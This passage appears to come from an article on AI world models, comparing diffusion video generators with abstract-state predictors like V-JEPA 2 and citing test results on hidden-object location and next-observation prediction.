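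Diffusion models also weaken the argument about leaves. A model that gives one best guess for every pixel would produce a blur, but a diffusion model can pick one plausible arrangement of leaves and draw it sharply. Drawing the leaves still takes computation, which is wasted for a robot deciding where to step. For a player in a generated world, though, the leaves are part of the product, and a model that predicted only an abstract state would need a separate renderer to draw them.

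An abstract state also doesn't automatically include what is out of view. V-JEPA 2 was better than the video generators at locating hidden objects, but it was still wrong by 45 degrees on average. In a separate test by Yin and colleagues, a probe used V-JEPA 2's activations to predict those of the next observation. It picked out the right one 13 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for reusing the activations from the last observation.
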